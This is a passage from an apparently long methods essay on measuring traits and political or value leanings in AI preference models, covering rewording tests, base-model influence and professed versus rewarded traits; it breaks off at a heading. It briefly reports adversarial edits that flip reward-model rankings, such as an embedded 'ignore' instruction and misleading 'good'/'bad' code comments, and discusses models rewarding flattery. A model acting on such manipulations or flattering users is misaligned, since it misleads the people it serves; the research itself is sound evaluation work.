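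The study is good evidence that these models tend to score certain survey answers above others when the choices are listed. It doesn't test whether the same opinions score well in an ordinary reply.

### Fulay and colleagues' political statements

A year earlier, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored political statements instead of answers to questions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Some pairs are close opposites, such as more or less regulation of business. Other pairs make claims about different things. For example, one pairs a statement about equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with a statement about marriage and traditional values.

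The researchers say they told GPT-3.5 to keep the style and length similar, although the prompt in their appendix doesn't include that request. They read samples of the pairs and had a small language model classify every statement. On average, it gave left-leaning statements a 0.81 probability of being liberal and right-leaning statements a 0.65 probability of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements were less distinctive. Because many pairs repeat a topic in slightly different words, the dataset contains far fewer than 13,855 independent items.

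It is unclear how the models received the statements. Fulay and colleagues give the prompts they used in training, such as "Can you tell me a true statement?", but none for the political test. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a later benchmark for language models, describes the test as assigning rewards to statements, which suggests that the statements had no prompt. If so, the two scores in a pair come from separate inputs, and their difference isn't a prediction of which statement annotators would prefer as a reply.

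The researchers began with three existing preference models: UltraRM, one from OpenAssistant and one from RAFT. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The researchers divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, so the scale of each model's scores didn't matter. Larger models showed a larger difference, though they also had different training data.

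To find out whether training on facts would remove the left lean, Fulay and colleagues trained new models to score true statements above false ones, with no human preference data. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and four datasets: Wikipedia facts, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They removed the little political content they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the difference usually grew with model size.

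One possible cause is style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the word. The researchers tested this with a simpler model that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. On the language models' simple facts, it showed the same political pattern as the Pythia models, so style is a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the Pythia models. This makes a simple effect of wording less likely for those datasets, but the simpler model couldn't detect subtler features of style. It also wasn't trained on human preferences, so it can't explain the lean of the three existing models.

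The lean varied by topic. A regression on the existing models' scores gave right-leaning statements an average disadvantage of 0.52, with a separate adjustment for each topic. On climate change the total disadvantage was about 1.37. On taxation the adjustment was +0.64, which turns the disadvantage into an advantage of about 0.13. That reversal is uncertain because the adjustment alone has a standard error of 0.18. The models trained on facts also favoured right-leaning statements on taxation, by about 0.03, and on the death penalty, by 0.15. The regression includes a term for each model, which removes differences in their average scores but not in their scale. Unless the researchers standardised the scores first, the model with the widest spread has the most influence on the results.

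Thousands of statements on many topics support a broader claim than a single item could, namely that these models tend to score left-leaning political text above right-leaning text. The results for taxation suggest that this tendency is a collection of separate leanings on different issues. The results don't show that the models would favour an assistant that calls itself left-wing.

### Survey items rewritten as replies

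Questionnaire research in 2026 appears to have focused mainly on language models. *PoliticsBench*, for instance, tests them in role-played political disputes. Ghate and colleagues' study from October 2025 is among the most recent to apply survey items to preference models, and the closest to ordinary use. The researchers matched each of 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to a question that a real user had asked in PRISM. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each question that took opposite sides without quoting the survey.

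Two of the six models were scalar preference models from Skywork and the other four were generative judges. With no information about the user, all six tended to favour replies that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. The secular lean is unlikely to come from length or tone, because the two replies answered the same question and the styles were balanced.

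The study is narrow because the secular lean is based on ten of the survey statements and a single language model wrote all the replies. The researchers also kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could pick the right reply when given the relevant facts about the user, which removed the more ambiguous cases. In some pairs, including ones on abortion, one reply was just more neutral than the other. A model's choice there may show how it treats neutral answers, and testing this would require a third reply that clearly takes the opposite side.

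## Testing whether the score survives rewording

The trait score cancels any fixed bonus for agreement, but it still depends on one wording of each statement, one pair of answer words and one layout of the prompt. A tester can test how much these choices matter by varying several at once and checking whether the score stays roughly the same.

### A crossed test

A crossed test combines every version of each feature with every version of the others. The four features that matter most are the paraphrase, the direction of the statement, the answer words, and the order in which the prompt lists the options. Five paraphrases, two directions, three answer pairs (such as "Yes"/"No", "Agree"/"Disagree" and "True"/"False") and two orders make 60 score gaps, or 120 scores, for each statement. This takes little compute with a scalar model, but more with a generative judge.

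The simplest version of this test uses one ordinary and one reversed item. Suppose a preference model has a gap of +1.0 on "I am agreeable" and +0.4 on "I am disagreeable". Half the difference between the gaps is the trait component, 0.3. Half their sum is the acquiescence component, 0.7. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the raw gaps that annotators would choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time for the first statement and 60% for the second. The trait component alone would give 57% for the first statement.

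This calculation assumes that the two effects add. Agreement has to be worth the same 0.7 whatever the statement, and the trait has to be worth the same 0.3 in both directions. With the other features included, the assumption is

$$g = d\,T + A + W + o\,O + \text{noise}$$

where $d$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, $T$ is the trait component, $A$ is acquiescence, $W$ is the effect of the particular answer words, and $O$ is the effect of listing the agreeing option first ($o = +1$) rather than last ($o = -1$). Here is an invented set of results that fits the equation.

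| Answer words | Option listed first | Gap, "I am agreeable" | Gap, "I am disagreeable" | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Yes/No | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Agree/Disagree | Agree | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Agree/Disagree | Disagree | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The trait component is 0.3 in every row, so it doesn't depend on the answer words or the layout. The value in the last column rises by 0.2 when the agreeing option is moved to the front, and by another 0.5 when the answers are "Yes" and "No". Most of the 0.7 in the first row was therefore a preference for the word "Yes" over "No", or for the option at the top of the list. A tester who had used only that row would have overstated the model's acquiescence.

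Agreeableness is hard to test this way because saying yes is itself agreeable. A preference model that rewards agreeable behaviour might favour "Yes" after both statements, and the subtraction would then count a real preference for displayed agreeableness as acquiescence. The 0.3 concerns only professed agreeableness.

### When the effects don't add

Two gaps can't show whether the assumption holds, because some pair of values for the two unknowns will always fit them exactly. The gaps of 1.0 and 0.4 would also arise if the trait were worth only 0.1 and the bonus for agreement were 0.9 after a pleasant statement but 0.5 after an unpleasant one. A model could easily behave this way if it had learned that agreeing with a pleasant statement is usually safe.

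Negated statements help to separate these possibilities. Suppose the gap is 0.6 on "I am not disagreeable" and 0.8 on "I am not agreeable". The two statements that claim the trait now average 0.8 and the two that deny it average 0.6, so the trait component falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The two statements that contain the word "agreeable" average 0.9, while the two that contain "disagreeable" average 0.5. Most of the original 0.3 came from the pleasant word. (If a model ignored "not" altogether, the trait component would come out as zero, which is the right verdict on a model that responds only to the adjective.)

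Uneven sensitivity to the trait does less harm than an uneven bonus, which can change the sign of the trait component as well as its size. If a model had no acquiescence and its gap was 0.8 on the ordinary item but only −0.4 on the reversed one, the formulas would give a trait component of 0.6 and a spurious acquiescence component of 0.2. The sizes would be wrong, but the trait component would have the right sign.

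### What paraphrasing does to preference models

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from ordinary replies rather than trait statements. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of replies from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which reply is better. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases and typing errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested seven scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative judges with 8 or 70 billion. Six of the scalar models are among the ten that Christian and colleagues studied.

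Wu and colleagues looked at rankings instead of raw scores. Quotation marks might reasonably lower a reply's score, but they shouldn't change the order of two replies that both have them. In the paper's opening example, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model reverses its preference after an edit that changes a few words but not the meaning.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model paraphrased both the prompts and the replies, changing "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", for example, to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 88% to 80% for InternLM's 20-billion-parameter model, from 83% to 68% for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, and from 91% to 75% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter generative judge also fell, from 92% to 82%, so neither greater size nor a generative design prevented the drop.

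A loss of 16 points means that at least 16% of the pairs changed order, and more did if some also moved from wrong to right. Paraphrasing lowered the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy more than putting a wrong letter in 30% of the words, which lowered it by about 5 points. Other changes improved accuracy. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and replies raised another model's from 71% to 83%. Several transformations barely affected the rankings but changed the rewards a lot, which matters for a trait score because it uses the size of each gap between rewards.

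Two other results bear on questionnaire design. When the prompt quoted the better reply and then told the model to ignore it, one model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Earlier questionnaire items left in the prompt could have a similar effect. Adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct Python code and "good" to each line of incorrect code reduced the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 93% to 22%, although the comments don't change what the code does. Evaluative words such as "good" or "agreeable" in a trait statement might likewise outweigh the statement's meaning.

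Not all of these losses show a fault in the preference models. The researchers checked only a small number of the automatic paraphrases by hand, and a paraphrase can remove the detail that made one reply better. Scores on the original RewardBench pairs may also be too high, because the models could have learned quirks of that benchmark. In the mathematics questions, for example, every correct answer had one format and every incorrect answer another, and swapping the formats cut the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score from 95% to 73%. A tester can avoid inaccurate paraphrases by having people confirm that each reworded trait statement means the same as the original.

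### Training a model to ignore paraphrase

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a preference model less sensitive to wording. They started from a Llama 3 model that others had already fine-tuned on instructions and trained it on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's set of rated replies. They then added a term to the loss:

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the rating the training data gives the reply $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of that reply. The second term penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently, with a weight $\alpha$ of 10. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard model without this term and another that simply used the paraphrases as more training data.

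The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost when the researchers paraphrased the test pairs. Chat Hard contains conversations where the replies differ subtly, and Safety tests whether the model favours a refusal when one is appropriate.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
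| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

The penalty helped a great deal in Chat and Safety, barely helped in Chat Hard, and made Reasoning slightly worse. The Reasoning result is hard to interpret because that category consists of code and arithmetic, which the paper's list of transformations excludes from paraphrasing. Across all 28 transformations, including many unlike anything in the training data, the penalty reduced the loss in every category. In Chat, the loss fell from 15.3 points to 7.9.

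The consistency penalty lowered accuracy on the original test pairs from 93.6% to 90.5% in Chat and from 84.6% to 78.9% in Safety. Some loss of accuracy is expected, since a model that gave every reply the same score would incur no penalty.

The fix may do little for questionnaires. The training paraphrased only the replies, because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early trials. In a yes/no questionnaire, the trait statement is in the prompt and the reply is a single word. The two answers also differ only in stance, which makes the items more like Chat Hard than Chat. A tester whose model had this training should still run the crossed test.

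### "Best" and "worst" as a reversed pair

A study by Christian and colleagues provides more direct evidence about reversed items. The researchers used ten preference models to score answers to questions about the greatest, best and worst thing ever. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, including word fragments, computer code and emoji, so they didn't have to choose candidate answers and couldn't miss a surprising favourite.

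In the search, even models from one developer differed greatly. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma favoured words such as "love" and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence. A 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama gave "freedom" its highest score, and most of its lowest-scoring items were fragments of code.

"Greatest" and "best" are near-paraphrases, and every model scored the tokens very similarly under both. "Worst" works like a reversed item, so a model that treated it as the exact opposite of "best" would have reversed the ranking, but no model did. Many tokens scored badly under both "best" and "worst", and a few scored well under both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

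The researchers then added each token's "best" and "worst" scores, and separately subtracted one from the other. The acquiescence and trait components are calculated the same way, except that the results are divided by two. In most models, subtraction put a word for happiness at the top, such as "joy" or "bliss", although one model had "pizza" there. Addition put noncommittal words such as "disputed", "subjective" and "depends" at or near the top of most models' lists. Some words therefore score well largely regardless of the question, and "Yes" might too.

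Scoring answers to only one direction of a question can also mislead. Several models gave very low scores to names of minority groups as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, which could be mistaken for hostility. A hostile model should have given those names high scores as answers to "worst", but in several models they were among the lowest-scoring answers when the scores for the two questions were added. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content taught the models to avoid the words in any context, which is a serious bias but different from hostility.

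The study gives writers of reversed items three reasons to doubt that the effects simply add. One is that a model's sensitivity depends on the question. When the question used "best", nine of the ten models separated positive words more finely than negative ones. The pattern should have reversed when the question used "worst", but it did in only five.

The range of scores can also shrink. The researchers swapped tokens in short answers of two or three tokens to find the lowest and highest scores the 2-billion-parameter model would give. The range was about 20.7 points for "best" and 17.1 for "worst". These figures are approximate because the search doesn't try every combination. If a trait statement has a similar effect on the range, the same preference will produce a smaller gap on the unpleasant version.

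The third reason is the bonus for common words, which was most widespread under the "worst" question after the researchers controlled for positive and negative meaning. A bonus that depends on the question doesn't cancel when the tester subtracts a reversed item's score from an ordinary item's score.

How well reversed items correct for word frequency depends on the questionnaire's format. When the answers are "Yes" and "No", any difference in how common they are favours the same answer on ordinary and reversed items, so much of it should cancel. When the tester scores whole sentences such as "I am agreeable" and "I am disagreeable", the adjectives are part of the reply. The more common adjective then shifts the score towards the same end of the trait every time, and reversing the items will not remove that shift.

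A tester could also use exhaustive search on the trait statements themselves, scoring every token as an answer to "I am agreeable" to see where "Yes" and "No" rank. If both rank below thousands of other tokens, the gap between them compares two answers the preference model scores poorly.

### Agreement between models and with people

To compare the models with votes on a public website, Christian and colleagues changed the question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The votes came from 12,515 users, who had made about 1.8 million comparisons. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The models' correlations with the human ranking were lower, between 0.22 and 0.39.

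Agreement was weaker for extreme items than the averages suggest. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one put "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The correlation between models and people was only 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest, and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Some disagreements were smaller than they sound. People ranked "Universe" first and the models ranked it about 320th on average, which is still in the top 5%. "Human sexual activity" differed much more, ranking 45th among people and around 5,900th among the models.

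These figures limit what rewording can establish. If a trait score holds across every paraphrase, it is a stable property of that preference model, but another model with a similar benchmark score might give the opposite result just as reliably.

### Stable averages from unstable items

A defender of questionnaires can accept this evidence about single items and reply that nobody should rely on single items. If rewording shifts each item's trait component at random, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the shift in the average over 40 independent items has a standard deviation of only about 0.13. Personality tests for people use many items for the same reason.

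*reWordBench* gives this reply some support. After paraphrasing, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model still ranked 68% of pairs correctly. Judging it by a single pair would have been misleading about a third of the time, but its tendency to favour better responses was clear over the whole benchmark. The close match between "best" and "greatest" also supports the reply, and the later study of base models used 54 wordings of its question rather than one.

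Yang's check of the prompt format is also consistent with this reply, since the rankings of the answers stayed the same. But changing the layout of one question is a mild test. The check didn't include a reversed version of the question, and the gaps between the answers' scores can change even when the rankings don't.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from item to item. If "Yes" has an advantage of 0.5 on every item, it will have the same advantage in an average over a thousand items. A bonus for pleasant adjectives will also remain if every ordinary item contains such an adjective. So averaging is a defence against random effects of paraphrase, but reversed, negated and reworded answers are still necessary for biases shared across items.

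### The dispute over language models' survey answers

Researchers who survey language models have had a similar argument. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) compared models' answers across paraphrases, translations and related questions, and found the answers relatively consistent, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) studied attempts to measure which culture's values a model shares, and found that the results changed considerably with how the researchers presented the questions.

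The two findings are partly compatible, because a model can give similar answers to two paraphrases in the same format but different answers when the format changes. Whether answers are consistent enough also depends on what the researcher needs from them. Small shifts may leave a model's overall position on a topic intact but change which of two countries it resembles more, if those countries' answers are similar. The crossed test therefore varies layout and answer words as well as paraphrase, and it should measure the stability of the final trait score, not just that of the individual answers.

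Yang proposes preference models as a way to avoid the problem. Scoring fixed answers removes refusals, invalid text and, in a scalar model, sampling noise.

Having a model score replies instead of generating them doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. The scalar models in *reWordBench* only scored fixed replies, and their rankings still changed when the text did. Both kinds of model have to process the question, and either can react to features unrelated to its meaning.

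When a language model refuses to say whether it is agreeable, the tester learns that it favoured neither "Yes" nor "No". A preference model scores answers the tester supplies, so the tester can learn this only by scoring a neutral answer too. Fixed answers make the measurement easier to repeat, but the tester still has to show that the result isn't just an effect of the wording.

### When to discard a trait score

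The clearest reason to discard a trait score is that its sign changes when only the answer words or the order of the options change. Suppose the "Agree"/"Disagree" rows in the earlier table had shown gaps of 0.1 on "I am agreeable" and 0.5 on "I am disagreeable". The trait component would be +0.3 with "Yes" and "No" and −0.2 with "Agree" and "Disagree". Averaging all four rows would give 0.05, which wouldn't describe the model's behaviour with either pair of answers. There is no reason to treat either pair as the correct one, so the tester has no trait score to report. Sign changes on a few items are less serious, because some will occur by chance when the components are near zero.

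The tester should also discard a score that depends on the adjective. If the trait component is 0.3 for "agreeable" and "disagreeable" but disappears once the negated statements are included, the model was favouring agreement with pleasant words. The same applies if the score holds for the original statements but not for new paraphrases that people have confirmed as equivalent. The tester should again bootstrap by group for that comparison. An interval that includes zero is a different outcome. The test found no clear preference, and the tester should report that instead of adding paraphrases until a preference appears.

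A trait component of 0.3 that stays the same across paraphrases, answer words and orders is usable even if acquiescence is as high as 0.7. High acquiescence does call for more caution, because a larger bonus for agreeing can differ more between ordinary and reversed items. To produce a false trait component of 0.3, the bonus would have to be 0.6 larger on ordinary items than on reversed ones. With an average bonus of 0.7, it could be 1.0 on ordinary items and 0.4 on reversed ones. With an average of 0.1, it would have to be 0.4 and −0.2, so the model would favour disagreement on reversed items, which is a much stranger pattern for acquiescence.

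If a neutral answer beats both "Yes" and "No" on nearly every item, the tester can keep the score but has to narrow the claim. The narrower claim is that the model favours one professed trait over its opposite when an assistant must choose between them, but favours a neutral answer over both.

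## Checking how much of the score comes from the base model

A trait score that stays similar when the statements are reworded is a stable property of the preference model, but it doesn't show that human raters favoured the trait. The model began as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, which may have linked sociability with kindness, or ambition with success. Preference data rarely include an assistant's claim to enjoy company. Where the data give little guidance about a trait, its score may depend on associations the model learned before preference training.

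### A difference between Llama and Gemma

Christian and colleagues (2025) had already found signs that the base model influences what a preference model favours. One developer had trained both the Gemma model that favoured "love" and the Llama model that favoured "freedom", using the same comparisons. Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words.

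For their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends", "support"). Many of its entries are stems such as "achiev", so the researchers wrote out the plausible endings, which gave 963 words, including 162 nouns. They then compared the ten preference models' median ranks for agency nouns and communion nouns across the 54 questions.

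When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower as answers than the Gemma models did. This difference reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, then with a d of 0.4, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal.

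The preference for agency is also only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both model families. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

Comparing these ten models can't isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama models has more than 8 billion. The developers also used different training methods and, in some cases, different data.

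### The same difference before preference training

The researchers therefore looked for the pattern in the language models themselves. They recorded the log probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions, using a fixed list to exclude common sentence openings such as "The". Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this, so the difference predates any training on preferences.

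To find the words that separate the models most, the researchers also calculated

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives a word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives it. Apart from a constant and a scale, the log difference is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the formula for the ideal trained policy. Multiplying by the average probability removes words that neither model would write. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 scores about 0.48, while one with probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ scores almost zero despite a larger log difference. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

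Among the 85,517 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The pairings are weaker evidence about values in general, since they used one question and two words that had stood out in the earlier study.

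*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases in language models. The biases of pretrained models still grouped mainly by pretraining after instruction data was swapped between the models.

### Training two base models on identical data

The most direct evidence comes from training runs by Christian and colleagues. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same comparisons and settings for both. One pair of runs went through about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's dataset twice. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 updates and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question. Each update used 16 comparisons, so the first copy had already trained on 16,000.

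The gap between the two models was widest in that first copy. It narrowed over the first four copies as the models moved towards each other, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". Llama's rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy". The preference data evidently affected both models, but not enough to remove their initial differences.

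To test whether more data would help, the researchers trained further pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

That number isn't a general threshold. In an exploratory run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork's data, and it still differed from Llama after about 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

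The gap also persisted in two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Both use a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps the language model's original output layer and trains it to go on generating text while a new layer learns to score replies. This is meant to preserve what the network has already learned, so it may also preserve the network's associations. Christian and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it separately.

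All these results concern one-word answers. The training runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how much data a larger model would need. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training the whole network might close the gap sooner. The measurements of the gap during training use a single positive question, without the reversed version that made the ten-model comparison convincing.

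Preference models can also differ by chance from one training run to another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting preference models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. They disagreed more on less familiar replies, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs. A tester who compares one Llama run with one Gemma run could therefore mistake a chance difference for a difference between the two model families. For agency and communion, the consistency across versions and sizes makes that unlikely, but a tester studying a new trait would not have that evidence.

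### When the data outweigh the base model

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found the opposite pattern. They trained several base models on comparisons from Reddit forums, where upvotes stand in for annotators' choices, and tested the models before and after training by putting short sentences such as "I am a woman" in front of the replies. Before training, the models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the same data, the models converged, favouring "I am a woman" over "I am a man" and "I am black" over the other racial descriptions.

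Replies with no added sentence came last with the Reddit data, but first or tied for first with Anthropic's dataset of machine-written replies. The comparison with the base models is less exact because the researchers asked those models in words which reply was better, instead of reading a reward score. The convergence after training and the change between datasets don't depend on that comparison.

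The conflict with Christian and colleagues may arise because the data contain more evidence about some features than others. People often describe themselves in Reddit comments, so the comparisons may contain plenty of evidence about such sentences, but few contain evidence about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". Most trait statements are probably closer to the "freedom" and "love" case, so there is a serious possibility that questionnaire scores are inherited from the base model.

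### A procedure for attributing a trait

The preference model's score before any preference training is meaningless because, as Yang and colleagues explain, developers usually add a scoring layer with random weights. The tester should give every item to the base language model and record the log odds of "Yes" over "No". If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, the log odds are 1.1. Log odds and reward scores are in different units, so the tester can compare only their signs and the order of the items. The tester then scores the items at frequent intervals during preference training, starting well before 16,000 comparisons, the point at which Christian and colleagues saved their first copy.

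The next step is to repeat the training with another base model and, if possible, another dataset, using several random seeds each time. Here are invented trait scores, standardised so that the models can be compared.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Base model B | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Changing the base model shifts the score by 0.4, and changing the dataset shifts it by 0.2. Neither shift explains the average score of 0.3, which might come from something both datasets reward or from associations both base models learned from similar text.

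A model trained on shuffled labels could help with that remainder. The tester swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random half of the pairs, so that the labels carry no information, and otherwise trains as before. Using such a model to attribute a trait is only a proposal so far. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained models this way to study the effect of unreliable labels. Their accuracy fell to chance and their scores bunched near zero, but the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the length of the reply. A tester should therefore match the lengths of the answers, repeat the shuffle several times and standardise the scores.

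If the trait persists across several shuffles, the labels can't be its source. If it disappears, the labels were necessary, but the annotators may not have favoured the trait. Suppose the base model associates sociability with helpfulness, and the annotators rewarded helpfulness without considering sociability. Training on the original labels would produce a preference for sociable answers, and shuffling the labels would remove it, even though the association came from the base model.

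Another useful check would be to train a model on correct labels for an unrelated subject, such as arithmetic. If the trait still appeared, the model could hardly have learned it directly from the comparisons. Fulay and colleagues did something similar when they trained models on factual statements and found that they still leaned left. But all of those models were built on Pythia, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lean came from the base model's associations or from subtle patterns in the facts.

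| Result | Likely source of the trait |
|---|---|
| Models trained on the same data keep the difference between their base models | Base model |
| Models trained on the same data converge, and new data move them all | Preference data |
| The difference narrows but remains, and new data move both models | Both |
| The trait appears with every base model and dataset but disappears with shuffled labels | Unclear, though the labels are necessary |
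| The trait persists across several shuffles | Base model or training method |

### From preference data to human raters

Even if a trait comes from the preference data, it may not reflect people's judgements. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 81,973 comparisons in the first version of Skywork's dataset. (Christian and colleagues used the second, slightly smaller version.) ArmoRM, a preference model built on Llama, supplied 73% of the labels, and GPT-4 supplied 10%. The paper credits humans with the other 17%. About half of those are safety examples labelled by a rule that favoured refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. That leaves 7,221 comparisons, or 9% of the total, based on people's ratings of how helpful the replies were.

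Llama models also wrote the replies that ArmoRM labelled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that preference models learn to reward the style of the language models used to produce their training data. So even when a tester correctly attributes a trait to the data, the trait could still be inherited from another developer's base model.

The tester can check the comparisons directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted stylistic features in 2,500 pairs of replies from the Skywork data. When only one reply in a pair used a list, the reply with the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They also had people judge pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a preference model and −0.12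 for people, so a model can favour a feature much more than people do.

For sociability, the tester would count the pairs in which only one reply claims to enjoy company. If there are very few such pairs, or if that reply wins about half the time, the model probably didn't learn the trait directly from the data. If it wins much more than half the time in the pairs that people labelled, that is evidence that the raters favoured the trait, provided the sociable replies weren't also better in other ways.

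## Comparing professed traits with rewarded behaviour

Whatever its source, a questionnaire score concerns what an assistant says about itself. Suppose a preference model scores "No, I don't flatter people" at 2.1 and "Yes, I do" at 0.4 as answers to "I flatter people". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the denial has a 0.85 probability of being preferred. A user then asks for comments on a poor essay. The model scores a review that calls the essay brilliant at 1.6 and a frank review at 0.9, so the flattering review has a 0.67 probability of being preferred. The model therefore favours flattering reviews even though it also favours answers that deny flattering people.

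The two results don't contradict each other, because the same annotator may like an assistant that promises candour and also like praise.

### Building the behavioural test

The test starts with ordinary requests that give the trait a chance to appear without mentioning it. For flattery, these could be requests for comments on essays, poems and business plans. The work should vary in quality, because praise for a good essay isn't flattery. Here are invented scores from one model.

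| Essay | Review that praises it | Review that criticises it | Praise minus criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Poor | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average of the two gaps, 1.15, measures how much the model favours praise overall. Half the difference between them, 0.45, measures how much the essay's quality affects that preference. The model responds to quality, but it still rewards flattery, because the gap for the poor essay is positive.

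The tester then needs pairs of replies that differ in the trait and little else. A language model can produce them by rewriting, but it tends to change other things too, such as the formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the trait to an ordinary reply, and the second removes it. They compare the two rewrites and discard the original, so both replies contain the kinds of changes the rewriting model tends to make.

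Length is simple to match, but quality can be difficult when the trait affects it. For example, a review that hides an essay's flaws is less useful than one that lists them. The tester can run two versions of the test. In the first, both reviews list the same flaws but only one adds lavish praise. In the second, the flattering review leaves the flaws out. If the model favours the flattering review only in the first version, it favours praise, but not over useful criticism.

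People who don't know the scores or the hypothesis should then check the pairs in random order, judging which reply shows more of the trait and whether the two are equally useful. The tester drops pairs that fail either check. The second version keeps its difference in usefulness, so for those pairs they check only that nothing else differs. A separate group can choose the reply they prefer, which shows whether the model favours the trait more than people do.

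### Correlating the two measures

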